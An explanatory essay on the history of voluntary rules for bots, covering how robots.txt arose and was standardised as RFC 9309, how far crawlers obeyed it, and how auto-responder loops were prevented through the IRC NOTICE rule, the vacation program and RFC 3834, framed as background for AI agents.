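# Voluntary rules for bots: why some lasted and others failed, and what that predicts for AI agents

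## Early bots and the rules they were asked to follow

A bot is a program that acts on a network service without a person directing each action. Search engines run bots that read web pages, mail systems run bots that answer messages for people on holiday, and volunteers run bots that tidy Wikipedia articles. A bot's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The host is whoever runs the site, server, channel or community that the bot visits.

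Since the late 1980s, hosts have asked bot operators to follow voluntary norms, which are shared rules that no law imposed and no technical barrier enforced. Operators followed some of these norms for decades. Hosts gave up on others and turned to enforcement, and a few were never widely adopted. This history is useful again because AI agents now visit the same sites. These are bots run by an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal a person has set, and their operators face many of the same requests.

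### Clients, servers and crawlers

On the web, a client is a program that opens a connection and sends requests, and a server is one that accepts connections and sends responses. Browsers are clients, and so are crawlers, which are bots that fetch a page, collect its links, fetch the linked pages, and so on. In the 1990s people also called crawlers robots, spiders or wanderers. Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British firm NEXOR who wrote much of the early etiquette for crawlers, disliked some of these names. He pointed out in *The Web Robots FAQ* that they suggest the software travels from site to site like a virus, when it only sends requests for documents.

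A request usually carries a user-agent string, which names the program that sent it. The sample request in the IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard for how web clients and servers exchange messages, has `curl/7.64.1`, the name and version of a command-line download tool. Considerate operators add the address of a page that explains their crawler's purpose. But the client writes the string itself and nothing in the request proves it, so a crawler can identify itself as a browser. Attribution, or tracing an action to the operator responsible, therefore depended from the start on operators giving a true name. Eichmann, who ran one of the first crawlers at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, already doubted in *Ethical Web Agents* (1994) that they always would. Eichmann thought agents were so useful that people would use them even if the agents had to imitate human browsing to escape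 detection.

### What went wrong

Web servers in the early 1990s were often modest machines that also did other work. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) describes a crawler that sent rapid requests to Koster's own site. The server had run without trouble for weeks, but it crashed after 170 retrievals in a row. In a separate trial, Koster sent the server, a Sun workstation, 20 requests at once, and it became extremely slow within minutes.

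Much of this load benefited nobody. One crawler fetched the same sequence of about 100 documents three times in four days, and its operator never published the results. Others downloaded images they could not process. Crawlers also got stuck in what Koster called black holes, where a script endlessly generates pages, each linking to another one level down. *Hey, I know, I'll write a WWW-exploring robot! Why not?*, an entry in an early web FAQ, warned that a crawler caught this way could bring servers "to their knees in minutes". Eichmann had encountered the problem himself. According to an attendee's notes kept at Columbia University, his 1994 talk gave the example of an online thesaurus that built pages on request, with each word linked to its antonyms, which were linked to theirs.

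Some early crawlers caused harm however few requests they made. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists crawlers that ran scripts with side effects, "such as voting", among the incidents of 1993 and 1994. A link that casts a vote looks like any other link to a crawler. The designers of HTTP dealt with this partly by giving site owners a duty. They defined some kinds of request as "safe", meaning that the client asks only to read. These include GET, the ordinary request for a page. If a site's editing software uses links ending in something like `page?do=delete`, the site's owner must make sure that a GET request does not delete anything.

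In 1993 a bug caused a program run by Richard Depew to post 200 messages to news.admin.policy, a group on the discussion system Usenet. The Internet Society (2017) dates the first use of the word "spam" to this accident, though unwanted bulk email goes back to an advertisement sent in 1978.

Most of these episodes look like carelessness, and the first rules were written on that assumption. Koster's *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) asked operators to name their crawler, give an email address, announce a run in advance, and stay near the machine in case someone complained. It asked them to run the crawler slowly, keep track of where it had been, and keep it away from search forms. It also asked them to give something back by publishing what they collected, because they were using other people's resources.

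A search engine's crawler puts load on a server once to serve many readers, while a crawler built into a browser does so for one person. Koster thought operators should not give browser-based crawlers to the public, because some users would abuse them and nobody could correct a faulty copy once it was out. Eichmann was more accepting of them and wrote separate duties for each kind of bot. Eichmann said bots that build a shared resource should make it generally accessible, while bots that act for an individual should send sensible questions to the right servers and prevent a user's request from having unforeseen consequences. Both kinds were also expected to give the host a traceable identity and work at a moderate pace.

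### How a rule becomes an RFC

Koster, an engineer, published his guidelines on his own web page. Other rules for bots went through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body founded in 1986 that writes internet standards and publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs (originally "Requests for Comments").

An RFC begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may write. In the usual route, described in the RFC Editor's *How RFCs Are Created*, a working group takes up the draft, debates it and revises it, often many times. The group's chairs judge, without a vote, whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means broad agreement after serious technical objections have had a proper hearing. The draft then goes through wider review, approval and editing, and receives a number. Some RFCs are published by other routes and don't represent a consensus, so an RFC number alone does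 not make a document a standard.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does not enforce its standards. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do a thing if you want to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate or police its use. The IETF's introduction adds that it does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet".

A rule can also last a long time without an RFC. Robots.txt is a text file at the root of a website in which the host lists the paths it asks crawlers not to fetch. Koster submitted a description of it as an Internet-Draft, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996), which expired in June 1997. The rule did not become an RFC until 25 years later, with the IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022).

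### Two problems that look alike

Alvestrand identified the benefit of a standard as interoperability, meaning that products from different makers work together. Such a standard solves a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by following the same rule and the choice of rule matters less. The name of the robots.txt file is a small example. Eichmann's 1994 paper gives it as `/robots.html`, so a crawler built from that sentence would have looked in the wrong place, missed the host's warnings about black holes, and entered them. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the host's gain and the second is the crawler operator's. The numbers are invented and serve only to rank the outcomes.

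| | Crawler looks for /robots.txt | Crawler looks for /robots.html |
|---|---|---|
| **Host uses /robots.txt** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Host uses /robots.html** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both sides have settled on a name, neither can gain by switching alone. Someone has to publish the convention, but after that both sides will mostly keep to it without enforcement.

Koster told operators that requesting one document a minute was far better than one a second, and one every five minutes better still. He acknowledged that this would slow a crawl but dismissed the concern, writing "what's the rush, it's only a program." The delay could be long. In February 1994, Eichmann's crawler recorded 12,398 pages with exactly five links each, which Eichmann attributed to an online thesaurus. Fetching that many pages takes about three and a half hours at one request a second, eight and a half days at one a minute,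 and 43 days at one every five minutes. Koster suggested rotating between sites to reduce the delay, but that doesn't help an operator crawling a single large site.

Suppose two operators crawl the same small server. Each gains by breaking a voluntary rule while the other keeps it, so they face a cooperation problem. An operator with a rival might see a reason to rush.

| | B crawls slowly | B crawls fast |
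|---|---|---|
| **A crawls slowly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A crawls fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first number is A's gain. If B is slow, A does better by going fast (4 against 3). If B is fast, A still does better by going fast (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the host, which suffers most of the damage when either operator speeds up. Publishing the rule more clearly does not help, because both operators already understood it. The payoffs have to change, for example because the operators have reputations to protect or because the host blocks their bots.

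A single norm can pose both a coordination problem and a cooperation problem. In the 1994 text of the robots.txt standard, the sample file closes off a path that a comment describes as "an infinite virtual URL space". An operator who obeys that line saves time and disk space. Another host may use the same `Disallow` line to close off pages that an operator badly wants, so obeying it means giving up something valuable. A rule can therefore begin as mostly a coordination problem and become a cooperation problem when the pages it covers become valuable, even if its wording never changes. A long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems if it comes from years when operators had little reason to disobey.

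### Telling whether a norm worked

It helps to ask three separate questions about any norm. The first is about adoption, meaning whether operators say they follow the rule. Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, told a web mailing list that most crawlers in operation either used robots.txt already or had promised to support it soon. This was evidence of adoption, though it came from the rule's main promoter.

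Compliance means that bot operators actually follow a rule, and the evidence has to come from behaviour, such as server logs. That evidence is hard to get because, although a log shows which programs fetched a forbidden page, a false user-agent string hides who ran them. What share of operators needs to comply also depends on the harm a violator can do. If one crawler can crash a server by sending 170 requests too quickly, a host has little protection even when nineteen in twenty operators behave well.

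The last test of a voluntary rule is whether it survives when incentives change. Eichmann warned in 1994 that commercial crawling services were coming. Three years later the journalist Andrew Leonard, in a passage that Croft Press' *Internet Agent Etiquette* reproduces, wrote that entrepreneurs had arrived and that the "flimsy fabric" of the robots.txt rule "offered little protection". Illyes (2024), in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, described the same rule as a de facto standard that had worked for over 20 years. The two may well have had different operators in mind, since Illyes works for Google, which operates one of the largest crawlers, and Leonard was writing about commercial newcomers.

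A website's incentive to allow bots can also change. In the 1990s the consulting firm Andersen ran BargainFinder, a bot that searched nine online stores for shoppers. Tech Monitor reported that the bot needed no special access, that Andersen saw no need to ask permission, and that several of the stores blocked it.

A norm is entrenched if most operators follow it, newcomers are expected to follow it, and it survives a change in incentives. Norms can fall short of this in three ways. Operators may never adopt the rule. They may adopt it and then ignore it, which can be worse for hosts because they keep relying on the promise. Or hosts may replace it with enforcement, by blocking, filtering, requiring proof of identity or going to court. Enforcement may satisfy a host if it keeps the server up, but it still counts as a failure of the voluntary norm because the request alone had stopped working.

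Hosts, standards bodies and legislators have tried these approaches since the late 1980s:

| Case | What operators have to do | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Keep crawlers out of the paths a host lists | From 1994; RFC in 2022 |
| Automatic replies | Avoid setting off endless exchanges between programs | From the 1980s |
| Usenet | Keep repeated posts under a counted limit | 1990s |
| Email | Meet the receiver's conditions for delivery | 1990s to 2020s |
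| Wikipedia | Get approval before a bot edits | From the 2000s |
| Chat networks, forums, code repositories | Follow each host's own terms | From the late 1980s |
| Opt-out signals such as Do Not Track | Honour a preference sent by a user's software | 2000s to 2020s |
| Courts and legislation | Obey a rule with legal force behind it | From about 2000 |
| AI crawlers and agents | Apply robots.txt to AI training and AI products | 2020s |
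| Signed identity | Prove who runs the bot | 2020s |

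## robots.txt: a request that crawlers read

Before robots.txt, a host who wanted a crawler to stay away had to find its operator and ask. Koster's 1993 guidelines told operators to agree to such requests without lecturing the host about why their project mattered, and not to work around barriers. One operator had bypassed Koster's own barriers to show how hard it is to limit access on the web, and Koster wrote that he "was ready to strangle this person". The guidelines also asked operators to support a simpler arrangement, in which hosts publish their wishes and crawlers look them up.

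### From proposal to convention

On 25 February 1994, Koster presented the arrangement to www-talk, a mailing list for people building the web (*Important*, 1994). He asked subscribers not to argue about whether robots were good or bad, because that debate "won't be resolved". His proposal needed no change to servers, browsers or HTTP. He called it "a partial solution" and reported that the major robot writers were in favour.

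This may not have been the first version. In July 1994 Koster reminded the same list of a proposal he had posted "last year". By then, on a separate mailing list for robots, most crawler authors had agreed on a text dated 30 June 1994. *Robots.txt*, an article later reposted to another mailing list, adds that the group shortened the file's name from RobotsNotWanted.txt. The agreed text, which The Web Robots Pages preserve, states that no standards body backed it, that nobody enforced it, and that its authors could not promise every crawler would use it.

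Popular histories tend to trace robots.txt to a single crawler. Fries (2025), in *Obituary*, accuses AI companies of killing robots.txt and says it began on 1 February 1994, when a faulty crawler called Websnarf crashed Koster's server. Websnarf's author, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, gave his own version in a comment on the MetaFilter thread *Can't we talk to the humans and work together?* (filthy light thief, 2017). He wrote the crawler in 1993 to teach himself the programming language Perl. While crawling one site, he saturated the site's connection, which was less than a quarter as fast as his employer's. By his account, the site's administrator sent an angry email and then came up with the protocol. Stross does not mention a crash. Sangaline (2017), in *Analyzing One Million robots.txt Files*, says the complaint came by phone.

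Koster's documents from the time support only part of this. The June 1994 text gives several kinds of trouble from various robots as the reason for the proposal and does not mention Websnarf. A crawler did crash Koster's server, but that was in the week he wrote his 1995 paper, long after the proposal. Stross's crawler may well have been one of the robots causing trouble, but the evidence that it was the cause of the proposal is Stross's recollection more than twenty years later.

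*Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (Koster, 1996) explains that the file had to be easy for site owners to write in an ordinary text editor and easy for programmers to parse, without anyone having to install anything. The drawback was that only someone with access to the server's top-level directory could edit the file, so users on shared servers had to ask an administrator. A short script could have merged each user's rules into one file, but Koster found that administrators were unwilling or unable to provide it. He concluded that even a tiny amount of extra work is "a major barrier for deployment".

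Koster opposed most of the suggested additions, usually because they made the file harder to write or parse. He turned down a scheme for sharing rules between robots because few sites wrote rules for particular robots. Some people wanted the file to list a site's preferred domain name, but he replied that HTTP should solve that problem. He also worried that crawler operators would support only some additions, leaving site owners unsure what a crawler would obey. He was more open to patterns that match the end of an address, such as `*.shtml`, and to a list of pages that crawlers were welcome to visit. He wanted any future version to be published as an RFC or backed by the World Wide Web Consortium, the other main standards body for the web.

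### What a crawler does with the file

*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current procedure. The crawler requests `/robots.txt` from the top level of the site. If the server redirects the request, the crawler should follow at least five redirects in a row, and it applies the rules it finds to the original site.

The file consists of groups, each with one or more `User-agent` lines that name crawlers, followed by `Allow` and `Disallow` lines that list paths. A crawler looks for groups with its own name, ignoring case, and combines them if there are several. If no group names it, it uses the group marked `*`, and if that group is missing too, no rules apply.

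The crawler then compares the path of each page it might fetch with the rules in its group, starting from the first character. It follows the longest matching rule, or `Allow` if there is a tie. It may fetch any page that matches no rule. Within a rule, `*` stands for any run of characters and `$` marks the end of the address.

Suppose a newspaper publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
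Allow: /archive/2021/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Two crawlers, ExampleBot and OtherBot, want the same three pages:

| Page | OtherBot | ExampleBot |
|---|---|---|
| `/archive/1999/a.html` | Closed: `Disallow: /archive/` matches | Open: nothing in its group matches |
| `/archive/2021/b.html` | Open: the `Allow` path has 14 characters and the `Disallow` path has 9 | Open: nothing in its group matches |
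| `/drafts/c.html` | Open: nothing in the `*` group matches | Closed: `Disallow: /drafts/` matches |

ExampleBot has its own group, so it skips the rules under `*`, even though the newspaper may have meant them to close its old archive to every crawler. To keep ExampleBot out, the newspaper has to repeat the archive rules in ExampleBot's group.

If a crawler requests robots.txt and the server replies with an error code from 400 to 499, such as 404 for "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. Codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server has failed, and the crawler must then treat the whole site as closed. If the failure lasts a long time (Koster and colleagues suggest 30 days), the crawler may act as if the file did not exist or keep using a saved copy. Otherwise it should not use a saved copy for more than 24 hours, so a host who closes a directory may have to wait a day before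 crawlers read the new rule.

A robots.txt file doesn't prevent a crawler from fetching the pages it disallows. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend measures such as passwords for hosts who need real protection. Anyone can read a robots.txt file, so listing a secret directory there reveals its location.

### Crawl-delay, Sitemap and the META tag

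Hosts eventually got several of the additions that Koster had discussed in 1996, including a way to set a crawler's speed. With a line such as `Crawl-delay: 10`, a host asks the crawler to wait ten seconds between requests. Koster had noted that the customary wait of at least 30 seconds was too short for some sites and too long for others, but also that a single number might not suit every part of a site. Sangaline tried to find out when and how the `Crawl-delay` line came into use, but could not.

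Microsoft and Yahoo supported the Crawl-delay line in robots.txt, but Google did not. Site owners could instead adjust Google's crawling speed through its Webmaster Tools, according to Search Engine Land's *Yahoo!, Google, Microsoft Clarify Robots.txt Support*. Sangaline found in 2017 that Google still did not support the line, and RFC 9309 leaves it out.

The robots META tag goes in a web page's own code, so an author can use it without access to the server's top-level directory. Koster recommended a tag of this kind in 1996, and Illyes dates these page-level controls to that year. Hosts had been using `Disallow` both to ask crawlers not to fetch a page and to ask search engines not to list it. The tag gave them a separate way to make the second request, since `noindex` asks a search engine not to list a page that its crawler has fetched. A crawler that obeys `Disallow` never sees a `noindex`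 tag on the same page, so a search engine may still list a page that uses both.

A `Sitemap` line gives the address of a list of the site's pages. It resembles `PleaseVisit`, the one new line that Koster thought worth adding to the file. According to Search Engine Land, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly adopted the Sitemaps format in late 2006, and in April 2007 they agreed to look for a sitemap's address in robots.txt. The request was easy to honour because it helped search engines find more pages.

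In June 2008 the three companies published matching descriptions of the rules they followed. Google (2008) listed `Disallow`, `Allow`, both wildcards, `Sitemap` and a set of META tags. Microsoft explained that the longest rule takes precedence when `Allow` and `Disallow` conflict. The companies also described a defence against false user-agent strings. A host can use reverse DNS to look up the domain name registered for a visitor's network address, then check whether that domain belongs to the search engine the visitor claims to represent.

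### How many sites used it, and which crawlers obeyed

*A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt* (Sun, Zhuang and Giles, 2007) covered 7,593 sites belonging to governments, newspapers, universities and large American companies. The share with a robots.txt file rose from 35% in December 2005 to 38.5% in October 2006. Newspapers had the highest share, at 46%, while only 15.4% of Asian universities had a file.

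Other samples gave very different results. Sun, Councill and Giles, in *BotSeer*, used lists of registered domain names and found the file on 2.26 million of 13.26 million sites, or 17%. Many registered domains have little or nothing on them, which probably explains much of the gap. Sangaline requested the file from a million of the most visited sites in 2017 and received 572,278 that looked genuine, or about 57%.

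Having a file does not always mean that the host made a decision. Sangaline found that a great many sites used something close to the default file that comes with WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025) says that "almost all" websites have a file, which is far more than earlier counts found, but it gives no supporting figures.

Crawlers did not always obey robots.txt. *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers* (Sun and Councill, 2010) examined a month of logs from four websites. On one site, crawlers broke or misread the rules in 11% of 2.75 million visits. The rates on two others were 6% and 10%. On the fourth, crawlers broke or misread no rules in 1.78 million visits, though a site that closes few pages gives them few chances to do so.

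Sun and Councill also built eleven test websites, each with its own set of rules, and recorded what visiting crawlers did. They graded the crawlers partly against Koster's 1996 draft, which had expired more than a decade earlier. Some of their results look different in the light of RFC 9309:

| What the researchers expected of the crawler | How often crawlers failed | Position under RFC 9309 |
|---|---|---|
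| Stay away if the server refuses access to robots.txt | 9.4% | The crawler may fetch anything |
| Wait as long as `Crawl-delay` asks | 6.8% | Not in the standard |
| Keep out of a directory listed under `Disallow` and then `Allow` | 5.6% | `Allow` wins the tie |
| Keep out of an allowed subdirectory if a `Disallow` for its parent comes first | 4.6% | The longer `Allow` rule wins |
| Obey a plain `Disallow` | 1.0% | Required |

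The standard later reversed or left out the four rules that crawlers broke most often. Crawlers rarely broke a plain `Disallow`, the part of the 1994 agreement that everyone read the same way. Much of the apparent misconduct was therefore disagreement about what the rules were. Googlebot broke or misread seven of the rules tested, yet it almost never entered a disallowed directory. It ignored `Crawl-delay` but left longer gaps between visits than the test site had requested.

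One test site had an `/email/` directory that appeared only in its robots.txt file, with no page linking to it. No crawler tried to visit it, so at least in this experiment, none used the file to find hidden pages.

These results are better evidence about crawlers that gave their real names than about the rest. One day's log from CiteSeer, a digital library of academic papers, contained 46 crawlers that called themselves Googlebot but used network addresses the researchers could not trace to Google. Other crawlers posed as browsers, and the researchers could recognise them only by their pattern of visits.

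### Why operators complied

In 1994 there were few crawler operators, and many of them knew each other. Koster kept a public list of active crawlers and thought it put "a certain community pressure" on their behaviour. Critics persuaded some authors to cancel the release of crawlers meant for the general public. This sort of pressure works when a group is small enough to watch, but by 2008 there were too many crawlers for that. Sun and colleagues counted 8,932 in the log of one large server. Peer pressure helps explain how the rule started, but not why the big search engines were still following it 14 years later.

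Compliance was also easy. A crawler needed to fetch only one small file per site, and obeying that file could keep it out of endless page traps that wasted its time. If ease mattered, operators should have been more likely to break the more burdensome rules. On the test sites, crawlers violated `Crawl-delay`, the more burdensome rule, about seven times as often as a plain `Disallow`. But `Crawl-delay` was also an unofficial addition that some operators had never agreed to follow, so the comparison can't show which reason mattered more.

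Operators skimped on checking robots.txt when it took effort. In 2007 Sun and colleagues observed that the Google, Yahoo and Microsoft crawlers relied on saved copies of the file, so they could keep following old rules after a host changed them. Some pages closed to crawlers ended up in search results.

Search engines had another reason to obey robots.txt. They needed sites' pages, and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent, so neither side gained much by provoking the other. Sites may also have had reason to give more access to the search engines that sent the most visitors. *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2007) found that sites' preference for a search engine rose with its market share. Of 2,925 robots.txt files, 877 opened more directories to Google's crawler than to crawlers they did not name, and only 25 opened fewer.

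*A Larger Scale Study of Robots.txt*, by Kolay, D'Alberto and colleagues, then surveyed about six million sites and found no significant preference for any search engine. It is probably the better guide to the web as a whole, although they all worked for Yahoo, which had a stake in the answer. The result is consistent with the idea of an exchange, because a site that wants visitors can admit every search engine. Many sites went further and invited crawlers in by listing a sitemap, as 231,658 did in Sangaline's 2017 sample.

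Software made compliance the default for many smaller operators. The Web Robots Pages recommended a Perl library with code for reading robots.txt, and Sun and colleagues reported that the open-source crawlers Websphinx, Jspider and Nutch checked the file unless an operator turned the check off. Missing software support could also hold a rule back. Python, a popular language for writing crawlers, comes with a robots.txt parser, but by Sangaline's account it did not support `Crawl-delay` until version 3.6.

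Of these reasons, the exchange of pages for visitors probably did the most to keep the rule in use once crawling became a business. It gave large companies a reason to comply that did not depend on knowing Koster or being watched by other operators. Compliance seems to have been weaker where the exchange was missing. Scrapers copy data for their own use and usually send nobody back to the site, and Sangaline, who worked for a web-scraping company, wrote in 2017 that small scrapers seldom respected robots.txt.

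Larger organisations were also starting to make exceptions. The director of the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, announced that the Archive would stop following robots.txt. The rule worked badly for an archive, although it had suited search engines deciding what to list today. Commenters in the MetaFilter thread had complained that anyone who bought a lapsed domain could add a robots.txt file and make the site's whole history disappear from the collection.

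Sangaline reports that from January 2017, Apple's crawler would fetch anything open to Googlebot unless the site excluded it by name. If a site admitted Googlebot and used `*` to exclude all other crawlers, Apple's crawler would therefore fetch its pages too. Apple still read the file, but it relied on a permission the site had written for Google.

### 28 years without a formal standard

The lack of an official text caused trouble. Among the files that Sun and colleagues collected, 282 had ambiguous rules and 18 had rules that contradicted each other. The researchers asked whether an empty `Disallow:` line blocked crawlers from everything or nothing. It blocks nothing under the 1994 text, but without an official standard even specialists could miss this. The researchers concluded that the web needed a better-specified standard.

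Search engines knew about the problem too. At a meeting covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Robots.txt Summit*, Dan Crow of Google noted the differences between search engines and asked whether to revive the effort to standardise the rules.

The trouble stayed manageable because hosts could expect every cooperative crawler to understand the most important part of the rule, a line such as `Disallow: /tmp/`. Crawlers disagreed mainly about combinations of rules, error codes and later additions, where a mistake usually meant a few unwanted visits or a page missing from search results. The 2008 announcement then partly served as a standard, because a host who wanted to appear in search results mostly needed to know how three companies read the file, and those companies had now published that information.

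An earlier RFC would have spared hosts and programmers some confusion, but it would not have made unwilling operators comply.

Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) argued that developers had interpreted the rules differently for 25 years, which made it hard for site owners to write them correctly. Google estimated that about half a billion websites relied on the protocol. It worked with Koster, webmasters and other search engines on a draft standard for the IETF. The draft extended the rules beyond HTTP to other ways of transferring files, and it required crawlers to read at least the first 500 kibibytes of a file (about half a million characters of plain English text).

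Google wrote that the draft of the new standard "doesn't change the rules created in 1994". That is fair for the original `User-agent` and `Disallow` lines, but the RFC did change rules in Koster's more extensive 1996 draft. It dropped the rule that crawlers follow the first matching line, which had made the order of the lines matter. It also reversed the advice to stay out of a site that refuses access to robots.txt.

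Three of the RFC's four authors worked for Google, and Sun and Councill had pointed out in 2010 that Google's way of resolving conflicts let it collect more pages. But some of the RFC's changes placed tighter limits on crawlers. The old draft let a crawler keep a copy of the file for seven days if the host set no other limit, and the RFC cut this to 24 hours. The RFC also required crawlers to hold off during a server failure, which the old draft had only recommended.

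## Preventing endless replies between programs

An operator that obeys robots.txt may have to give up pages it wants. Operators of bots that answer messages have much less to gain by breaking the rules, because the likely result is an endless exchange with another bot. Programmers were guarding against this by 1985, nine years before robots.txt, and software still includes the checks they wrote.

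### How a loop grows

Suppose Ana and Ben both go on holiday and switch on auto-responders, programs that answer every incoming email with a note that the owner is away. Just before leaving, Ana emails Ben. Ben's auto-responder replies to Ana, and Ana's replies to that reply. Each reply triggers one more, and nothing ends the exchange. If each message takes ten seconds to arrive, the two programs send 8,640 a day, or about 121,000 in a fortnight.

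A mailing list makes the problem much worse because it forwards whatever it receives to all its members. Suppose four members are away and their auto-responders reply to the list's address. One ordinary message then produces four replies. Each of those triggers replies from the other three auto-responders, for a total of 12 more, assuming that each program ignores its own messages.

| Round | Replies between Ana and Ben | Replies on a list with four auto-responders |
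|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 108 |
| 5 | 1 | 324 |
| Total after 10 rounds | 10 | 118,096 |

If the list has 200 members, the fifth round alone delivers 64,800 emails. In this kind of bug, one message triggers several, and each of those triggers the bug again. Programmers call it "sorcerer's apprentice mode", the term Moore (2004) uses in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*.

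Loops are easy to break, though. Ana and Ben's loop ends the first time either program doesn't reply. On the list, if two of the four auto-responders don't reply, the other two send a total of two replies each round, and the total stays there. If three don't reply, the exchange ends after a single reply. A rule against loops can therefore help a lot before everyone follows it, whereas one carelessly run crawler could crash a server no matter how well the others were run.

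### The NOTICE rule on IRC

Internet Relay Chat (IRC) is a text chat system in which servers pass messages between people and bots. Text is sent with one of two commands, PRIVMSG for ordinary messages or NOTICE. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993), also known as RFC 1459, defines one difference between them, which is that programs must never reply automatically to a NOTICE. Even servers must not answer one with an error message. The rule was meant to stop loops between "automatons", which Oikarinen and Reed described as clients with "either an AI or other interactive program controlling their actions".

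A bot author could apply this by sending every automatic reply as a NOTICE and ignoring every incoming NOTICE. If bot A does both, it can get into a loop with bot B only if B answers notices with ordinary messages. If B ignores notices, A's first NOTICE ends the exchange, even if B sends its own replies as ordinary messages. If B answers with a NOTICE, A ignores it.

The practice was older than the RFC. An IRC program could query another to find out which software it was running, and ircII (1999), the notes of an early IRC client, records that the client had been sending its automatic answers to such queries as notices for at least seven years.

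Client software then spread the rule to people who might never have read it. The EPIC client turned a script's reply to an ordinary message into a NOTICE. If a script tried to answer a NOTICE, EPIC (2006) displayed an error instead of sending the message. In another client, irssi, the help text *notice* stated that bots and scripts usually replied with a NOTICE. Developers also cited the RFC to each other. In 2001, a user asked whether a package of bots could respond to notices as well as ordinary messages, and the answer on the IRCServices mailing list quoted the rule.

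Parts of the rule have since weakened. According to ircdocs, a guide to how IRC works today, bots don't commonly send notices because some clients highlight them, which irritates users. A bot that replies with ordinary messages gives other bots no sign that they should stay silent. Some server programs also depart from the rule. In a 2021 bug report, progval reported that UnrealIRCd answered a NOTICE to a nonexistent channel with an error, and that InspIRCd did so intentionally, while Ergo and the Charybdis family of servers followed the RFC. These errors probably do little harm, since they arrive as numbered codes that bots have no reason to answer.

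Matrix, a newer chat protocol, adopted the same idea with `m.notice`, a message type meant for automated clients. Matrix's *NoticeMessage*, an early description, said bots "ought to ignore" such messages. Matrix later strengthened the wording to say that those messages "must never be automatically responded to".

### From the vacation program to RFC 3834

Email has no separate command for automatic replies, so programmers had to find other clues. The Unix program `vacation` sent automatic replies for people who were away. According to its 1985 Berkeley manual, *VACATION(1)*, the program did not reply if the sender's address contained `-REQUEST@`, which was typical of mailing lists, or if the message had the header `Precedence: bulk` or `Precedence: junk`. A header is a labelled line at the top of an email, and senders used this one to mark mass mailings.

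By 1988 the program had more checks (Berkeley, 1988). It replied to each sender at most once a week, and only if the owner's name appeared in the "To" or "Cc" line. It also ignored messages from addresses such as `MAILER-DAEMON`, which mail systems use to report failed deliveries.

Moore turned this kind of practice into a standard, RFC 3834, in 2004. By Moore's account, Jeroen Houttuin had written drafts on the subject in the mid-1990s that were never formally published, and a draft by Jacob Palme defining a header for labelling automatic messages had stalled over minor objections. As with robots.txt, programs were following the main rules long before an RFC described them.

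Moore's example of a well-behaved vacation program makes roughly these checks:

```
Stop if the message looks like spam or contains a virus.
Stop if it has an Auto-Submitted header.
Stop if its return address is missing, empty or typical of error reports.
Stop if it does not name the owner among its recipients.
Stop if it is marked Precedence: list, bulk or junk.
Stop if the program has answered this sender in the past 7 days.
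Otherwise, send one reply to the return address.
```

The `Auto-Submitted` header shows whether a program or a person sent a message. A program uses the value `auto-replied` when it answers another message and `auto-generated` for any other automatic message, such as a nightly report. The value `no` means that a person wrote the message, and RFC 3834 generally allows programs to answer it. Moore did not recommend any particular use of the `Precedence` header, because it was never standard and programs interpreted it differently. A responder may still add it to discourage replies from older software.

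The return address in the list above is the one mail servers use for reporting problems, not the "From" line that people see. The receiving server records it in a header called `Return-Path`. Moore told programmers to send automatic replies only to that address. A person may have set the "Reply-To" line to a whole mailing list, expecting people to use judgement before answering, and a program can't tell whether its reply should go to everyone. An auto-responder may leave the return address on its own reply empty, written `<>`, and other programs must not reply to a message that has an empty return address.

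Under these rules, Ana's question passes every check and Ben's auto-responder answers it. The answer is labelled `auto-replied` and has an empty return address. Either is enough to keep Ana's auto-responder silent, so the exchange ends after one automatic message. If Ana's program is badly written, ignores both signs and replies to the "From" address, the exchange ends after two, because Ben's program has already answered Ana that week. On the mailing list, all four programs stay silent because the original message is addressed to the list and not to the people who are away.

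The label works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it, whereas a program can apply the weekly limit alone. A program that applies the limit sends any address at most one notice a week, however badly the other program behaves. The limit fails only if the other program writes from a new address each time.

### Why the rules lasted

An operator who breaks these rules usually suffers from it. Ben's mailbox fills up as fast as Ana's, and the extra messages bring nobody any visitors, data or money. These incentives have stayed the same since the 1980s, unlike those for robots.txt, which changed when pages became valuable. Complying is also easy, since each check takes only a few lines of code.

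Most people who set up a holiday notice have never heard of RFC 3834, however, so neither reason can have influenced them directly. They comply because the programmer who wrote their software made the choice for them. In OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, the `vacation` program waited a week by default before answering the same sender again, but users could change the interval. Setting it to 0 made the program answer every message, which OpenBSD called "quite dangerous" in the manual because it could cause "I am on vacation" loops. A later version changed the meaning of 0 so that the program never sent a person more than one reply, which protected even users who hadn't read the warning.

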